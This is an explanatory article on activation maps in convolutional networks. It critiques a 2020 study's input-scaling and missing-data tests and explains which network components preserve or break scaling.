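# Testing neural networks with activation maps: responses to input scaling and missing data, and what they explain

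## What is an activation map, and how is its sensitivity tested?

An activation map, or feature map, is the grid of numbers that one filter of a convolutional neural network produces for one input. Convolutional networks process data arranged on a grid, such as photographs, sound spectrograms or temperatures along a rod over time. The data pass through a series of layers, each of which applies small sets of weights, called filters, at every position of the grid. Training adjusts these weights, usually from random starting values, until the network's outputs are close to the right answers on a set of examples. An activation map keeps the layout of the input, so researchers can draw it as an image and see where in the input the filter responded strongly.

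Convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020. Transformers then took over, in 2021 according to *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025). Several well-known methods for looking inside a network come from the convolutional years, and many of them start from activation maps. A simple one is to alter the input in a known way and compare the maps before and after.

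### Sliding a kernel over a grid

In its simplest form, a filter is a small grid of weights called a kernel. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives a worked example. The input is a 3×3 grid holding the numbers 0 to 8, row by row, and the kernel is a 2×2 grid with 0 and 1 in its top row and 2 and 3 in its bottom row. The layer places the kernel over the top left corner of the input, multiplies each weight by the input value beneath it, and adds the four products. It then moves the kernel one step and repeats the calculation.

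| Position of the kernel | Input values beneath it | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19 |
| Top right | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 1×0 + 2×1 + 4×2 + 5×3 = 25 |
| Bottom left | 3, 4, 6, 7 | 3×0 + 4×1 + 6×2 + 7×3 = 37 |
| Bottom right | 4, 5, 7, 8 | 4×0 + 5×1 + 7×2 + 8×3 = 43 |

The four sums, arranged by kernel position, form a 2×2 output. It is smaller than the input because the kernel fits in only two positions along each side. In general, an input n values wide and a kernel k values wide give an output n − k + 1 values wide, unless the designer adds padding, a frame of zeros around the input. The operation is technically a cross-correlation, since a true convolution flips the kernel first. Because training finds the weights, the flip doesn't change what a layer can compute, and people in the field call both operations "convolution".

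The layer uses the same four weights everywhere, so it needs far fewer parameters than a layer that connects every input value to every output value. Fleuret calculates in *Convolutions*, a course handout, that connecting a 256×256 colour image to an output of the same size in that way would take about 39 billion weights. Sharing the weights also makes the output a map, because each number in it measures the same pattern at a different place.

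Most layers then add a bias, a learned constant that does not depend on the input, to each weighted sum. They pass the result, called the pre-activation, through a non-linear function. Without such functions, a stack of layers could compute no more than a single layer of weighted sums.

Dive into Deep Learning's *Multilayer Perceptrons* describes the two of these functions that matter here. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps any number into the range between −1 and 1. It is almost a straight line near zero, where tanh(0.1) is 0.0997, but it flattens quickly, so that tanh(1) is 0.76 and tanh(3) is 0.995. If the layer in the example had a bias of −30, its four pre-activations would be −11, −5, 7 and 13. ReLU would turn them into 0, 0, 7 and 13. Tanh would turn them into numbers within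 a ten-thousandth of −1 or 1, leaving almost no difference between the outputs for 7 and 13.

Writers differ on which stage they call an "activation map". Fleuret uses the term for the output of the convolution. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), an early study of the inside of an image classifier, describes feature maps that have already passed through ReLU and so contain no negative values. The choice can determine what a test finds, since ReLU may hide a change in a negative pre-activation.

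Real inputs usually have several channels, which are stacked grids of the same size. A colour photograph has three, for red, green and blue. A filter has a separate kernel for each channel, and the layer adds the results position by position into one output map, as *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) describes. In a lecture example from Li and colleagues, a layer applies six filters, each 5×5 and three channels thick, to a 32×32 image with three channels. Each output value is the sum of 75 products plus a bias, and the layer produces six activation maps of 28×28 values, which become the input channels of the next layer. A network's depth is its number of layers, although the lecture also uses "depth" for the number of channels.

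The receptive field of a value in a map is the region of the input that can affect that value. The 19 in the small example depends on four input values. If a second layer applied another 2×2 kernel to the four sums, the resulting number would depend on all nine input values. Each further layer of this kind widens the field by one row and one column, so values in deeper maps depend on larger areas of the input.

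### Kernels that compute differences

Some kernels have an obvious meaning. A kernel with the weights 1 and −1 side by side subtracts each value from its left-hand neighbour. Dive into Deep Learning applies it to a white picture with a black band down the middle, where white is 1 and black is 0. The map is 1 along the edge from white to black, −1 along the edge from black to white, and 0 everywhere else. Turning the picture on its side makes the map zero everywhere, because the kernel compares only horizontal neighbours.

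The textbook then trains a layer to recover the kernel from the picture and the correct map. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the error. After ten rounds, the weights in one run were 1.04 and −0.93.

Taking the difference between neighbouring values is also the standard way for a computer to approximate a derivative, the rate at which a quantity changes. A partial differential equation relates a quantity's rates of change along several variables, such as position and time. The equation for heat in a rod, for instance, relates how fast each point warms to how the temperature curves around it. The finite-difference version of such an equation stores the quantity on a grid and replaces each derivative with differences between nearby grid values, divided by the grid spacing. These differences are weighted sums of neighbouring values, so a small kernel can compute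 them, which makes physical equations convenient for testing whether a network has learned something definite.

### Three pictures that people confuse

Each raw activation map corresponds to one filter and one input. Computing it doesn't require choosing an output of the network, so a photograph of a cat and a dog gives the same activation maps whether the viewer is interested in the cat or the dog.

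An attribution map scores each position of the input by its estimated influence on an output, and here the choice of output matters a great deal. The best-known example has "activation" in its name. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, which builds an attribution map out of activation maps. The method takes the network's score for one class, say "cat", and computes how much that score would change with a small change in each value of each activation map in a late layer. It averages these rates over all positions of a map to give one weight per map. Then it adds the maps together using the weights and applies ReLU. In symbols, with Aₖ for the k-th activation map and αₖ for its weight,

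Grad-CAM map = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + αₖAₖ + …).

The result is a coarse heat map, with 14×14 values for the two image classifiers that Selvaraju and colleagues mention. Viewers usually see it stretched over the photograph. Unlike an activation map, which it resembles and matches in size, the heat map depends on the chosen class. A filter that responds strongly to the image contributes nothing if its weight for that class is zero, and asking about "dog" instead of "cat" changes the weights and therefore the heat map.

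The remaining picture is a synthetic image that strongly excites a chosen unit or channel. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes how to make one by starting from random noise and repeatedly making small changes to the pixels that raise the activation. This tends to produce high-frequency noise, so researchers add constraints that favour more natural-looking images. The picture is a possible input to the network, whereas an activation map is a result of running it. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that such images describe a model overall, not its prediction for a particular photograph. They can still be a useful warning to anyone reading activation maps, because one unit in *Feature Visualization* responds to cats, foxes and cars, and a bright spot in its map would not distinguish between them.

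The terminology is unsettled, so readers have to check the formula to see what a paper means by "activation map". *Feature Visualization* notes that some earlier work used the phrase "feature visualization" for attribution. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) define an "activation map" as the gradient of a layer's activation with respect to the input, or how fast the activation changes as each input value changes. In more common usage, this is close to an attribution map, but for an internal layer instead of the final output.

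### Changing the input and measuring the map

In a sensitivity test, an experimenter makes a known change to the input, measures how an activation map changes, and uses both to infer something about the network. In the small example, replacing the 4 in the centre of the input with 0 changes the map from 19, 25, 37 and 43 to 7, 17, 33 and 43. The values fall by 12, 8, 4 and 0. Dividing these by 4, the size of the change in the input, gives 3, 2, 1 and 0, which are the kernel's weights in reverse order. Someone who had never seen the kernel could therefore work it out from this one test, because the layer computes only weighted sums. In a network with several layers and non-linear functions, the same kind of change mixes the effects of many kernels, and the size of the effect may depend on the rest of the input.

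We consider two changes to the input. Input scaling multiplies every input value by the same constant, and a gap is a region of missing data. A network cannot run on an empty cell, so the experimenter has to put a number there, called the fill value, such as the zero in the example above. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *TIME*, made both changes to the inputs of a small network for physical equations and called the network explainable because the effects were visible in its activation maps. Zeiler and Fergus had earlier used gaps in image research, covering parts of photographs with a grey square to find out which parts a classifier depended on.

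Input scaling, which is easily confused with resizing, multiplies the input's values without changing its dimensions. Multiplying the 3×3 grid by 10 gives a 3×3 grid with values from 0 to 80. Doubling its width and height by copying each value into a 2×2 block gives a 6×6 grid with values still from 0 to 8, and the same kernel then produces a 5×5 map. In a photograph stored with black as zero, multiplying the values changes the brightness, while doubling the width and height makes the objects larger. Zeiler and Fergus used "scaled" to mean resized when they tested scaled, shifted and rotated images. They found that their network's output was stable under resizing, but that result is not evidence about the effect of multiplying pixel values.

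### What a response could be evidence for

The inference is the hard part of such a test, because the same change in a map can be evidence for claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that the map changes when the input does. Establishing it takes only the two maps and a measure of the difference between them. The comparison can still be informative, for instance when it shows where a disturbance in the input appears in the network and how large it is there.

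A stronger claim is that the network has learned structure in the data, such as the edges of objects or an equation that the measurements obey. This is plainly true of the textbook's recovered edge kernel, because training moved its random weights close to 1 and −1, and those values compute the difference that the examples contained. But a kernel of random weights would also give different numbers after a pixel changed. Evidence of learning has to come from a feature of the response that depends on training, and the experimenter has to specify that feature.

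The claim that the map explains the network's behaviour is stronger still, and different in kind, because it requires a link from the map to what the network does. If the edge kernel sat in a larger network whose next layer gave its map a weight of zero, the map would still respond to every edge, and the kernel would still be a product of training, but the map would have no effect on the output. Cirillo and colleagues therefore treat viewing activations as a source of hypotheses about which internal signals matter, and leave the testing to interventions, in which a researcher changes an activation directly and measures the effect on the output.

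## What did the 2020 test on a network for physical equations do?

Singh and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin ran the scaling and missing-data tests on a network so small that they could write down in advance what most of its weights should be. They trained the network, called TIME ("transparent, interpretable, model-adaptive and explainable"), on solutions of partial differential equations. Their aim was to get kernels that a physicist could read as the equation behind the data, not to solve such equations faster. The two tests take up two short paragraphs near the end of the paper, and they make little sense unless one knows what the network computes.

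### Four kinds of equation, drawn as images

A numerical solver produced 101 synthetic images for each of four kinds of equation. Each image has 50×50 values, with position running down the image and time across it. Singh and colleagues trained the network on 80% of the images and kept the rest for validation.

| Kind | Equation | What it describes | Encoder weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | b ∂v/∂t − a ∂v/∂x = q | A pattern travelling at a fixed speed | 8 |
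| Elliptic | a ∂²u/∂x² = p | The steady state that diffusion settles into | 8 |
| Parabolic | b ∂u/∂t − a ∂²u/∂x² = p | A quantity spreading out over time, such as heat | 8 |
| Coupled | The elliptic equation for u, with b ∂v/∂t − ∂(uv)/∂x = q | A travelling pattern v whose speed depends on u | 40 |

In these equations a and b are constants, and p and q are source terms, which add or remove the quantity at particular places. The right-hand side is zero wherever there is no source. Each image comes with a record of the sources at the two ends of the spatial range.

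### A network with eight weights

TIME's encoder predicts the sources at the two ends from an image, and its decoder tries to rebuild the image from that prediction and, to some extent, the encoder's maps. Singh and colleagues use the decoder mainly as a visual check, so the kernels that matter are in the encoder.

All of these kernels are 2×2. The layers have no padding or biases, and the hidden layers use tanh. The number of layers follows the order of the equation, meaning the most times it differentiates any quantity, so the elliptic and parabolic encoders have two layers. The paper's text describes the hyperbolic encoder as a single layer with four weights, but the parameter table lists eight. After the last convolution, the encoder averages its map along the space axis until two values remain for each time step. Training reduces the mean squared difference between those values and the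 true sources.

Training took about eight minutes on one consumer graphics card. The error settled near 10⁻¹², compared with 10⁻¹⁴ when the correct kernels were in place. The smaller error suggests that the images obey the finite-difference version of each equation almost exactly, so an exact solution existed for the network to learn.

Singh and colleagues also gave training a push in the right direction. They added a "zero-sum regulariser", a penalty that grows as the weights of a kernel move away from a total of zero. Its effect is clearest for a smooth input u, where the weighted sum computed by a small kernel is approximately

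S·u + Sₓ·∂u/∂x + Sₜ·∂u/∂t + smaller terms.

S is the sum of the kernel's weights. Sₓ is the sum of each weight times its distance down the kernel, and Sₜ is the same sum with distance across the kernel. When S is zero, the kernel responds only to changes in u, not to the value of u itself. Training still has to find Sₓ and Sₜ, which determine the direction of change that the kernel measures.

In *PDE-Net*, Long, Lu and colleagues (2017) had constrained several such sums at once, tying each kernel to a derivative they chose beforehand. Singh and colleagues object that the experiments do not clearly show how PDE-Net's larger kernels, 3×3 and 5×5, represent those derivatives. Their own penalty left more to training, but it still pushed the kernels in TIME to behave like derivatives from the start.

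### Reading the kernels as an equation

Köhler (2026), in *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back*, argues that neural architectures mirror the classical ways of putting such equations on a grid. In TIME the correspondence is easiest to see in the hyperbolic kernel, which has 0 and −1 in its top row and −1 and 2 in its bottom row. It doubles the value in the bottom right corner, then subtracts the value one step earlier in space and the value one step earlier in time. This equals the change over one step in space plus the change over one step in time. (The minus sign in the equation depends on which way the pattern travels.)

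Suppose the two earlier values are 4 and 6. If the corner value is 5, the kernel gives 10 − 4 − 6 = 0, so the data obey the discrete equation. If the corner value is 8, the kernel gives 16 − 4 − 6 = 6. The activation map is therefore a residual map, with values near zero where the input obeys the learned equation and away from zero where it doesn't. Singh and colleagues call it a "zero-feature map" and propose it as a check when the correct kernels are unknown. In their trained networks, the values of these maps were around 10⁻⁷.

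The elliptic equation contains a second derivative, so it takes two kernels. The one in the first layer has −1 above 1 in its right-hand column and zeros on the left. The one in the second layer has 1 above −1 in the same column. For three neighbouring values u₁, u₂ and u₃ along the space axis, the first layer computes u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. The second layer subtracts the later difference from the earlier one:

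(u₂ − u₁) − (u₃ − u₂) = −u₁ + 2u₂ − u₃.

The pair acts as one taller kernel with weights −1, 2 and −1, the standard finite-difference form of a second derivative with its sign reversed. The values 3, 5 and 7 lie on a straight line and give 0, while 3, 5 and 10 give −3. This calculation leaves out the tanh between the layers, so it is accurate only when the differences are small.

The parabolic pair is harder to reconcile with its equation. Its first kernel is the same as the elliptic one, and its second has 0 and 1 in the top row and −1 and 0 in the bottom row. An input that rises by one unit per time step everywhere violates the heat equation without a source, because nothing is supplying the heat. But the first kernel takes differences between neighbours in space, which are all zero for this input, so the residual map is zero as well. Conversely, the input u = x² + 2t satisfies the heat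 equation with a = b = 1, yet the two weighted sums give −2 everywhere.

No choice of weights would fix this while both kernels sum to zero, because applying two such kernels in a row cancels any steady rise in time. Singh and colleagues work out the combined kernel only for the elliptic case, where it is correct. The problem matters here because the missing-data test used the parabolic network.

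The coupled network has a layer that multiplies two maps together, so that u can affect how v travels. Its largest weights, 316.4 and −316.4, take the difference of this product across space, and another kernel with weights of −3.2 and 3.2 takes the difference of v across time. A transport equation has terms of these kinds. One of the network's first-layer kernels contains a single 1 and three zeros, so it just copies v. Its weights sum to 1, so the zero-sum penalty cannot have held for every kernel.

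### What happens at the wrong depth

Singh and colleagues trained elliptic networks with one, two and three layers, using one kernel per layer, to support their rule that depth should match the order of the equation. Their activation error is the size of what remains in the activation map after training.

| Layers | Training error | Activation error | Training epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | About 10⁻² | 3 |
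| 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | About 10⁻⁷ | 60 |
| 3 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ | About 10⁻⁴ | 120 |

The two-layer network did best by a wide margin, and only its kernels combine into the elliptic operator. The single layer could not have succeeded, because a 2×2 kernel covers two positions in space and a second difference requires three.

A third layer need not do any harm. A kernel with a single 1 and three zeros would pass small values on almost unchanged, as one does in the coupled network. But the zero-sum penalty discourages such a kernel and favours taking differences a third time. Some of the advantage of two layers may therefore come from the penalty. An experiment without the penalty would have separated its effect from that of the number of layers.

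In another comparison, the network still had two layers, but the first had two or three kernels instead of one. It predicted the sources with training errors of around 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, which would be excellent in most applications, but its kernels no longer resembled the known operator, a second derivative. One kernel had weights of 0.45, −0.01, −0.24 and −0.19. The weights in each of these kernels still summed to within about 0.01 of zero, so a zero sum is weak evidence that the network found the equation.

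### The two tests

To test scaling, Singh and colleagues multiplied one image from the elliptic problem by 1000 and drew the resulting activation maps. They report that the scaling "translates linearly in the maps" and refer the reader to an earlier figure of the unscaled maps for comparison. A network without biases can scale its activations almost linearly regardless of what it has learned, as long as its tanh units stay in the range where tanh is nearly linear.

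To test missing data, the researchers gave the parabolic network one image with data missing in the middle of the spatial range at every time step. The activation map showed a horizontal feature at that position. They describe this as the network identifying the missing information, but any kernel that compares neighbouring values will respond where altered values meet unaltered ones.

Neither test includes a numerical measurement. To check that a map scales linearly, one could divide the new map by the old one, position by position, and see how close the ratios come to 1000. A picture is a poor substitute because plotting software often fits the colours to the range of the data, which makes a map multiplied by exactly 1000 look identical to the original. For the missing data, one could compare the height of the stripe with the ordinary variation in the map.

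Singh and colleagues also don't state what fill value they used. They call the change "missing data in the form of external perturbation", which could mean zeros, some other constant or a disturbance added to the existing values. A kernel that computes differences responds differently to each of these. It might barely respond to a gap filled with a value close to its surroundings.

Each test used a single image from one kind of equation, so the results don't show how much the response varies from image to image. The tests also didn't include an untrained network of the same design, with random weights, to show what training had contributed.

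### Interpretable, explainable and transparent

Singh and colleagues' conclusion from the tests depends on what they mean by "explainable". They adapt two of their three definitions for physics from *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017).

An interpretation maps an abstract concept into a form a person can understand. For Montavon and colleagues, the concept is typically a class such as "boat". For Singh and colleagues, it is an operation in space and time, expressed as a kernel. An explanation is a collection of features, in that understandable form, that contributed to a decision in a given example. The standard example is an attribution map for the answer "boat". Singh and colleagues use "explanation" for the boundary conditions, the reconstructed images and the constants that scale the kernels, all of which a person can check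 against the physical system.

Singh and colleagues take their definition of transparency from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Transparency means having a sense of how the model works, either as a whole ("simulatability") or part by part ("decomposability"). A model is simulatable if a person can work through its calculations in a reasonable time. TIME easily meets this standard, because one value in a two-layer residual map takes twenty multiplications and a few evaluations of tanh. Lipton also lists algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure and includes whether it is sure to reach a unique solution, but Singh and colleagues leave this out.

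Singh and colleagues conclude that TIME is explainable because "the effects of scaling and missing data visually manifest in the activation maps". This does not follow from their own definition, which requires identifying the features that contributed to a decision. The tests record how a map changed, but not how that change affected the predicted sources or the decoder's reconstruction. Singh and colleagues call their tests sensitivity analysis, and Montavon and colleagues warn that such an analysis explains variation in a function, not its value. It can identify what would make a picture look more or less like a car without explaining why the network classified it as a car.

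### The evidence from the kernels

Comparing the learned kernels with known operators is separate from the two tests and gives better evidence that TIME learned something. The zero-sum penalty only pushes the weights toward a sum of zero. It does not require the elliptic network to measure change in space, or the hyperbolic network to combine space and time equally, so if training produced such weights, they came from the data.

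It is less certain how much of the match came from training. Doubling every weight in the first elliptic kernel and halving every weight in the second leaves the combined kernel unchanged, apart from the effect of tanh, so the data give little reason to prefer weights of exactly 1 and −1. The elliptic solution also does not change over time, so the left and right columns of a kernel should multiply the same values, and moving weight from one column to the other should make no difference. The one-layer network spread its weights over both columns, with 0.2 and 0.7 above −0.2 and −0.7, but the two-layer network is reported with exact ones and zeros. Singh and colleagues give a training time for runs "without a domain-guided initialization", which suggests that other runs started from weights based on the known equations. They do not say which kind of run produced the published kernels.

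A later experiment by Agyei-Baah, Rahman and Smith (2026), in *An Interpretable Convolutional Neural Network Framework for Fluid Dynamics*, avoids most of these problems. They trained a single layer with three weights and no non-linear function to predict the next time step of a diffusing flow from the current one. Because there is only one layer, no second kernel can compensate for a change of scale. They started from five different sets of random weights, and training produced the same final weights each time. After they removed the part of the kernel that copies the current value and divided by the known diffusion constant, the weights were 1.00003, −1.99997 and 1.00003. The textbook values are 1, −2 and 1. One of their three conditions for a correct kernel is that its weights sum to zero. Their method can enforce this with a penalty, but they usually omit it.

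Agyei-Baah and colleagues also found a limit that is relevant to TIME, whose images all came from a solver. Their data in that experiment came from a finite-difference solver, so the kernel only had to recover the rule that had generated its training examples. When they trained it on exact solutions of the same equation for a single flow, the kernel learned different weights that suited that flow. It returned to the general values only after they trained it on a range of starting and boundary conditions.

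## What must happen when every input value is multiplied by a constant?

A scaling test can be evidence of learning only if a network that has learned nothing could fail it. Many networks cannot fail it, because their architecture makes the activation maps scale with the input whatever the weights. The correct response also depends on the equation behind the data. For some equations, a correctly trained network's response should not scale with the input at all.

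### Why a ReLU network without biases always scales

Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues proved in *Robust and Interpretable Blind Image Denoising via Bias-Free Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) that a network with ReLU and no biases is homogeneous, meaning that f(ax) = a f(x) for every positive number a.

The proof follows the input through one layer. Each weighted sum has the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, so multiplying every input value by a multiplies the sum by a. ReLU then compares the sum with zero. A positive sum stays positive, and ReLU passes on a times the old value. A negative sum stays negative, and ReLU replaces it with 0, which is a times the old 0. The layer's output is therefore a times what it was before, and the same argument applies to the next layer. With W₁ to W_L for the weights of the L layers and R for ReLU,

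f(ax) = W_L R(… R(W₁ax)) = a W_L R(… R(W₁x)) = a f(x).

The proof holds for any weights and, because it proceeds layer by layer, for every intermediate activation map. The textbook kernel with weights 0, 1, 2 and 3 turned its small grid into 19, 25, 37 and 43. If the grid's values were ten times as large, the results would be 190, 250, 370 and 430, and the results from a kernel of four random numbers would also grow tenfold. The constant must be positive because ReLU leaves 2 unchanged but turns −2 into 0, so multiplying an input of 2 by −1 doesn't multiply the output by −1.

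The result also holds for networks that are not plain stacks of convolutions. Mohan and colleagues point out that it holds with skip connections, which carry a map past some layers and add it to, or stack it with, a later one. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove it for variants of ReLU that multiply negative numbers by a small constant instead of removing them, and for pooling layers, which replace each neighbourhood of a map with its average or largest value. Well-known image classifiers such as AlexNet and VGG use only these kinds of layers, so removing their biases is enough to make their class scores homogeneous.

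Scaling also gives little evidence about which function a network computes. Multiplying every pixel value in an image by ten also multiplies the average, the maximum and the difference between two neighbouring pixels by ten. *Approximating Positive Homogeneous Functions with Scale Invariant Neural Networks* (2023) proves that bias-free ReLU networks with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous homogeneous function as closely as desired. This class includes a physicist's finite-difference operator, but also countless functions unrelated to the equation.

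Some designers build an even stronger property into a network. The acoustics model in *Quadrature-Aware Complex-Linear Neural Operator for Boundary-to-Field Prediction in Resonant Acoustics* (2026) predicts a sound field from vibrating sources. Its learned parts receive the source positions and the frequency, but not the amplitudes, which enter only as multipliers in a final sum. Doubling the amplitudes therefore doubles the predicted field, even before training, and silent sources give a silent field without any training examples of silence.

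### Layers that break the rule

Most networks contain at least one component that is not homogeneous. The table shows how several common components respond when their input is multiplied by ten.

| Component | Original input and output | Ten times the input | Output if it scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, weight 1, no bias | 0.4 gives 0.4 | 4 gives 4 | 4 |
| ReLU, weight 1, bias −0.5 | 0.4 gives 0 | 4 gives 3.5 | 0 |
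| GELU | 1 gives 0.84 | 10 gives 10.0 | 8.4 |
| Tanh | 1 gives 0.76 | 10 gives 1.0 | 7.6 |
| Softmax | 1 and 2 give 0.27 and 0.73 | 10 and 20 give 0.00005 and 0.99995 | 2.7 and 7.3 |
| Batch normalisation at test time, stored mean 2 and variance 1 | 3 gives 1 | 30 gives 28 | 10 |
| Layer normalisation | 1, 2 and 3 give −1.22, 0 and 1.22 | 10, 20 and 30 give −1.22, 0 and 1.22 | −12.2, 0 and 12.2 |

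A bias sets an absolute threshold. The unit in the second row outputs zero for the faint input and responds to the strong one, so scaling up the input would seem to add a feature to its map. In a ReLU network, multiplying the input by *a* has the same effect as dividing every bias by *a* and then multiplying the output by *a*. For the unit in the table, the bias becomes −0.05 and the output is 0.35, or 3.5 after the final multiplication by 10.

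This equivalence makes the choice of constant important. As a grows, the biases matter less, and the network behaves almost like its bias-free version. Raising the input from 40 to 400 raises the same unit's output from 39.5 to 399.5, a factor of 10.1. A test that only increases large inputs could therefore miss the effect of the biases, which a test that also shrinks the input would reveal.

GELU, short for Gaussian error linear unit, is a smooth alternative to ReLU common in transformers. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) defines it as x multiplied by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal random variable is at most x. Φ is close to a half near zero and close to 1 for large positive x, so GELU roughly halves small inputs and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. Multiplying an input of 0.01 by 1000 therefore multiplies the output by about 1984. According to *On the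 Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), multiplying GELU's inputs by a constant other than 1 does not multiply all its outputs by the same factor.

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Multiplying the scores by a constant above 1 keeps their order but pushes the largest result towards 1. Many classifiers apply softmax only at the end, and Hesse and colleagues count it as part of the training loss, so their theorem covers the scores before softmax. Transformers also use softmax inside the network to determine how much each position draws on the others, so it can alter the internal maps.

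Normalisation layers adjust the size of activations to keep training stable, and the two main kinds respond very differently to scaling. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, both computed from the current batch during training. At test time, as *Batch Normalization* (2015) explains, the means and variances are fixed, so the layer multiplies by a constant and adds a shift. The shift acts like a bias and breaks the scaling rule. Mohan and colleagues removed the additive terms from batch normalisation along with the ordinary biases, because either would have made their theorem inapplicable.

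Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the activations for a single input and divides by their standard deviation. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) shows that multiplying one input by a constant has no effect on the layer's output, because the weighted sums, their mean and their standard deviation all scale by the same factor, which cancels in the division. This assumes that no earlier bias or other non-homogeneous step has changed the proportions between the values. RMSNorm, a popular simplification, doesn't subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square of the activations. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) proves that its output is also unaffected by scaling its input.

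Such a layer erases any multiplier, so finding no change after it when an image is multiplied by 1000 doesn't show that the network is robust or that it ignores the image. Dividing each image by its own standard deviation before it enters the network removes the multiplier from every map, so an experimenter needs to say whether the multiplication came before or after this step.

Markou (2026), in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, tested a network that has no biases and whose batch normalisation divides by a fixed standard deviation without subtracting a mean. Markou measured the error as the size of f(ax) − a f(x) divided by the size of a f(x), which is zero for a homogeneous network. At test time, the error was exactly zero for multipliers of ¼, ½, 2, 4 and 8, and below 0.0001 for multipliers that are not powers of two, such as 1.3 and 3.7. Adding a single layer normalisation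 raised it to about 0.9. The exact zeros are possible because computers store numbers in binary, so multiplying by a power of two normally causes no rounding. For the same reason, a multiplier of 1024 would give a cleaner test than 1000.

### Output that scales while the maps stay the same

Designers can also restore the lost scale. *Towards Robust Image Denoising with Scale Equivariance* (2025) describes a module that does this inside the network. The module normalises the activations, then multiplies them by values computed linearly from the original activations. These values grow with the input, so the module's output does too.

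Saied and Fleuret (2026), in *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, do it from outside. Their wrapper subtracts the image's mean μ, divides by its standard deviation s, runs any network g on the result, and then reverses both steps:

f(x) = s · g((x − μ)/s) + μ.

If every value of x is multiplied by a, so are μ and s, and the input to g stays the same. The output is therefore exactly a times the old one, even if g contains biases, softmax and layer normalisation. (The practical version adds a tiny constant to s to avoid dividing by zero, so the scaling is slightly inexact for almost uniform images.) The activation maps inside g do not change. A scaling test on this network would therefore show a perfectly proportional output and unchanged maps, even if the weights were random.

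Physics models use the same method. In *When can a neural operator replace a coarse solve?* (2026), two non-linear networks receive source terms divided by their overall size, and a final step multiplies the predicted solution by that size. This is meant to help the networks handle sources outside the range of their training data. The rescaling works because the underlying equations allow it. The designers supplied this knowledge, so the networks did not have to learn it.

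### What tanh does in the 2020 network

Singh and colleagues' network has no biases, but its hidden layers use tanh, so the theorem doesn't apply. Its output can still scale almost perfectly if its pre-activations are small. For small z, tanh(z) is approximately z − z³/3, which falls short of z by a fraction of about z²/3. The table applies the study's multiplier of 1000 to four possible pre-activations.

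| Pre-activation | After multiplying by 1000 | Tanh of the new value | Growth of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 (10⁻⁷) | 0.0001 (10⁻⁴) | 0.0001 | 1000 times, to within a few parts in a billion |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.0997 | 997 times |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.762 | 762 times |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1.000 | 100 times |

The first row matches the values of around 10⁻⁷ that Singh and colleagues report for their finished maps. If all the pre-activations were that small, linear scaling would be inevitable. But the elliptic network's finished map is the difference between neighbouring slopes from the first layer, so a steep straight line gives large first-layer values and a residual map of zero.

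Suppose the slope is 0.01 per grid step on one side of a point and 0.02 on the other. This kink violates the equation unless there is a source at that point, and the second layer computes it as 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01. After multiplication by 1,000, the first-layer pre-activations are 10 and 20. Tanh maps both to within a hundred-millionth of 1, so their difference is about −0.000000004 instead of −10. In the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use, tanh(10) rounds to exactly 1, so the difference is exactly zero and the map is blank at the kink, as it would be on a straight line.

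Some violations of the equation would still produce a response, though a smaller one than linear scaling would give. If the slope changed from 0.01 to −0.01, the two saturated values would be 1 and −1, a difference of 2 instead of 20. At the end of the rod, a source that makes the slope jump from 0 to 0.01 would produce a response of size 1 instead of 10. The places where the equation fails would therefore be more informative than the blank interior, and the predicted sources would be an obvious thing to check.

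Singh and colleagues reported linear scaling, which suggests that their network was in the small-value range. Tanh stays within 1% of a straight line only for inputs below about 0.17, so the slopes before scaling must have been below about 0.00017 per step. Over the 49 steps of their grid, a solution with a constant slope could vary by at most about 0.008 from end to end. That is possible, but a reader cannot confirm it because the paper's text does not give the first-layer values or the range of the images.

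The finished maps may also be too small to be reliable. Numbers stored in 32 bits have about seven significant digits, so if the image values were near 1 and the network ran at this precision, a map with values around 10⁻⁷ could be mostly rounding error. Rounding errors grow roughly in proportion to the numbers that produce them, so such a map would also become about 1000 times larger without containing any information about the equation.

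Linear scaling in a tanh network is therefore evidence that the pre-activations stayed small, and random weights of similar size would be equally likely to produce it. Much larger networks also respond linearly to small signals. *The Symbol of the Surrogate* (2026) measures how trained solvers for physical equations respond to weak test signals at different spatial frequencies. These solvers use GELU, which is also nearly linear over a short enough range. Between amplitudes of 0.0001 and 0.1, the measured response per unit of signal stayed within 1% of its value at 0.01. The response departed from linearity only as the amplitude approached 1.

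### When a multiple of a solution is also a solution

In a linear equation, the unknown quantity and its derivatives appear only in separate terms, each multiplied by a known coefficient. The heat equation b ∂u/∂t − a ∂²u/∂x² = 0 is an example. If u solves this equation, so does ku for any constant k, because replacing u with ku multiplies both terms by k and they still cancel. If u solves the equation with a source p on the right-hand side, ku solves it with a source kp.

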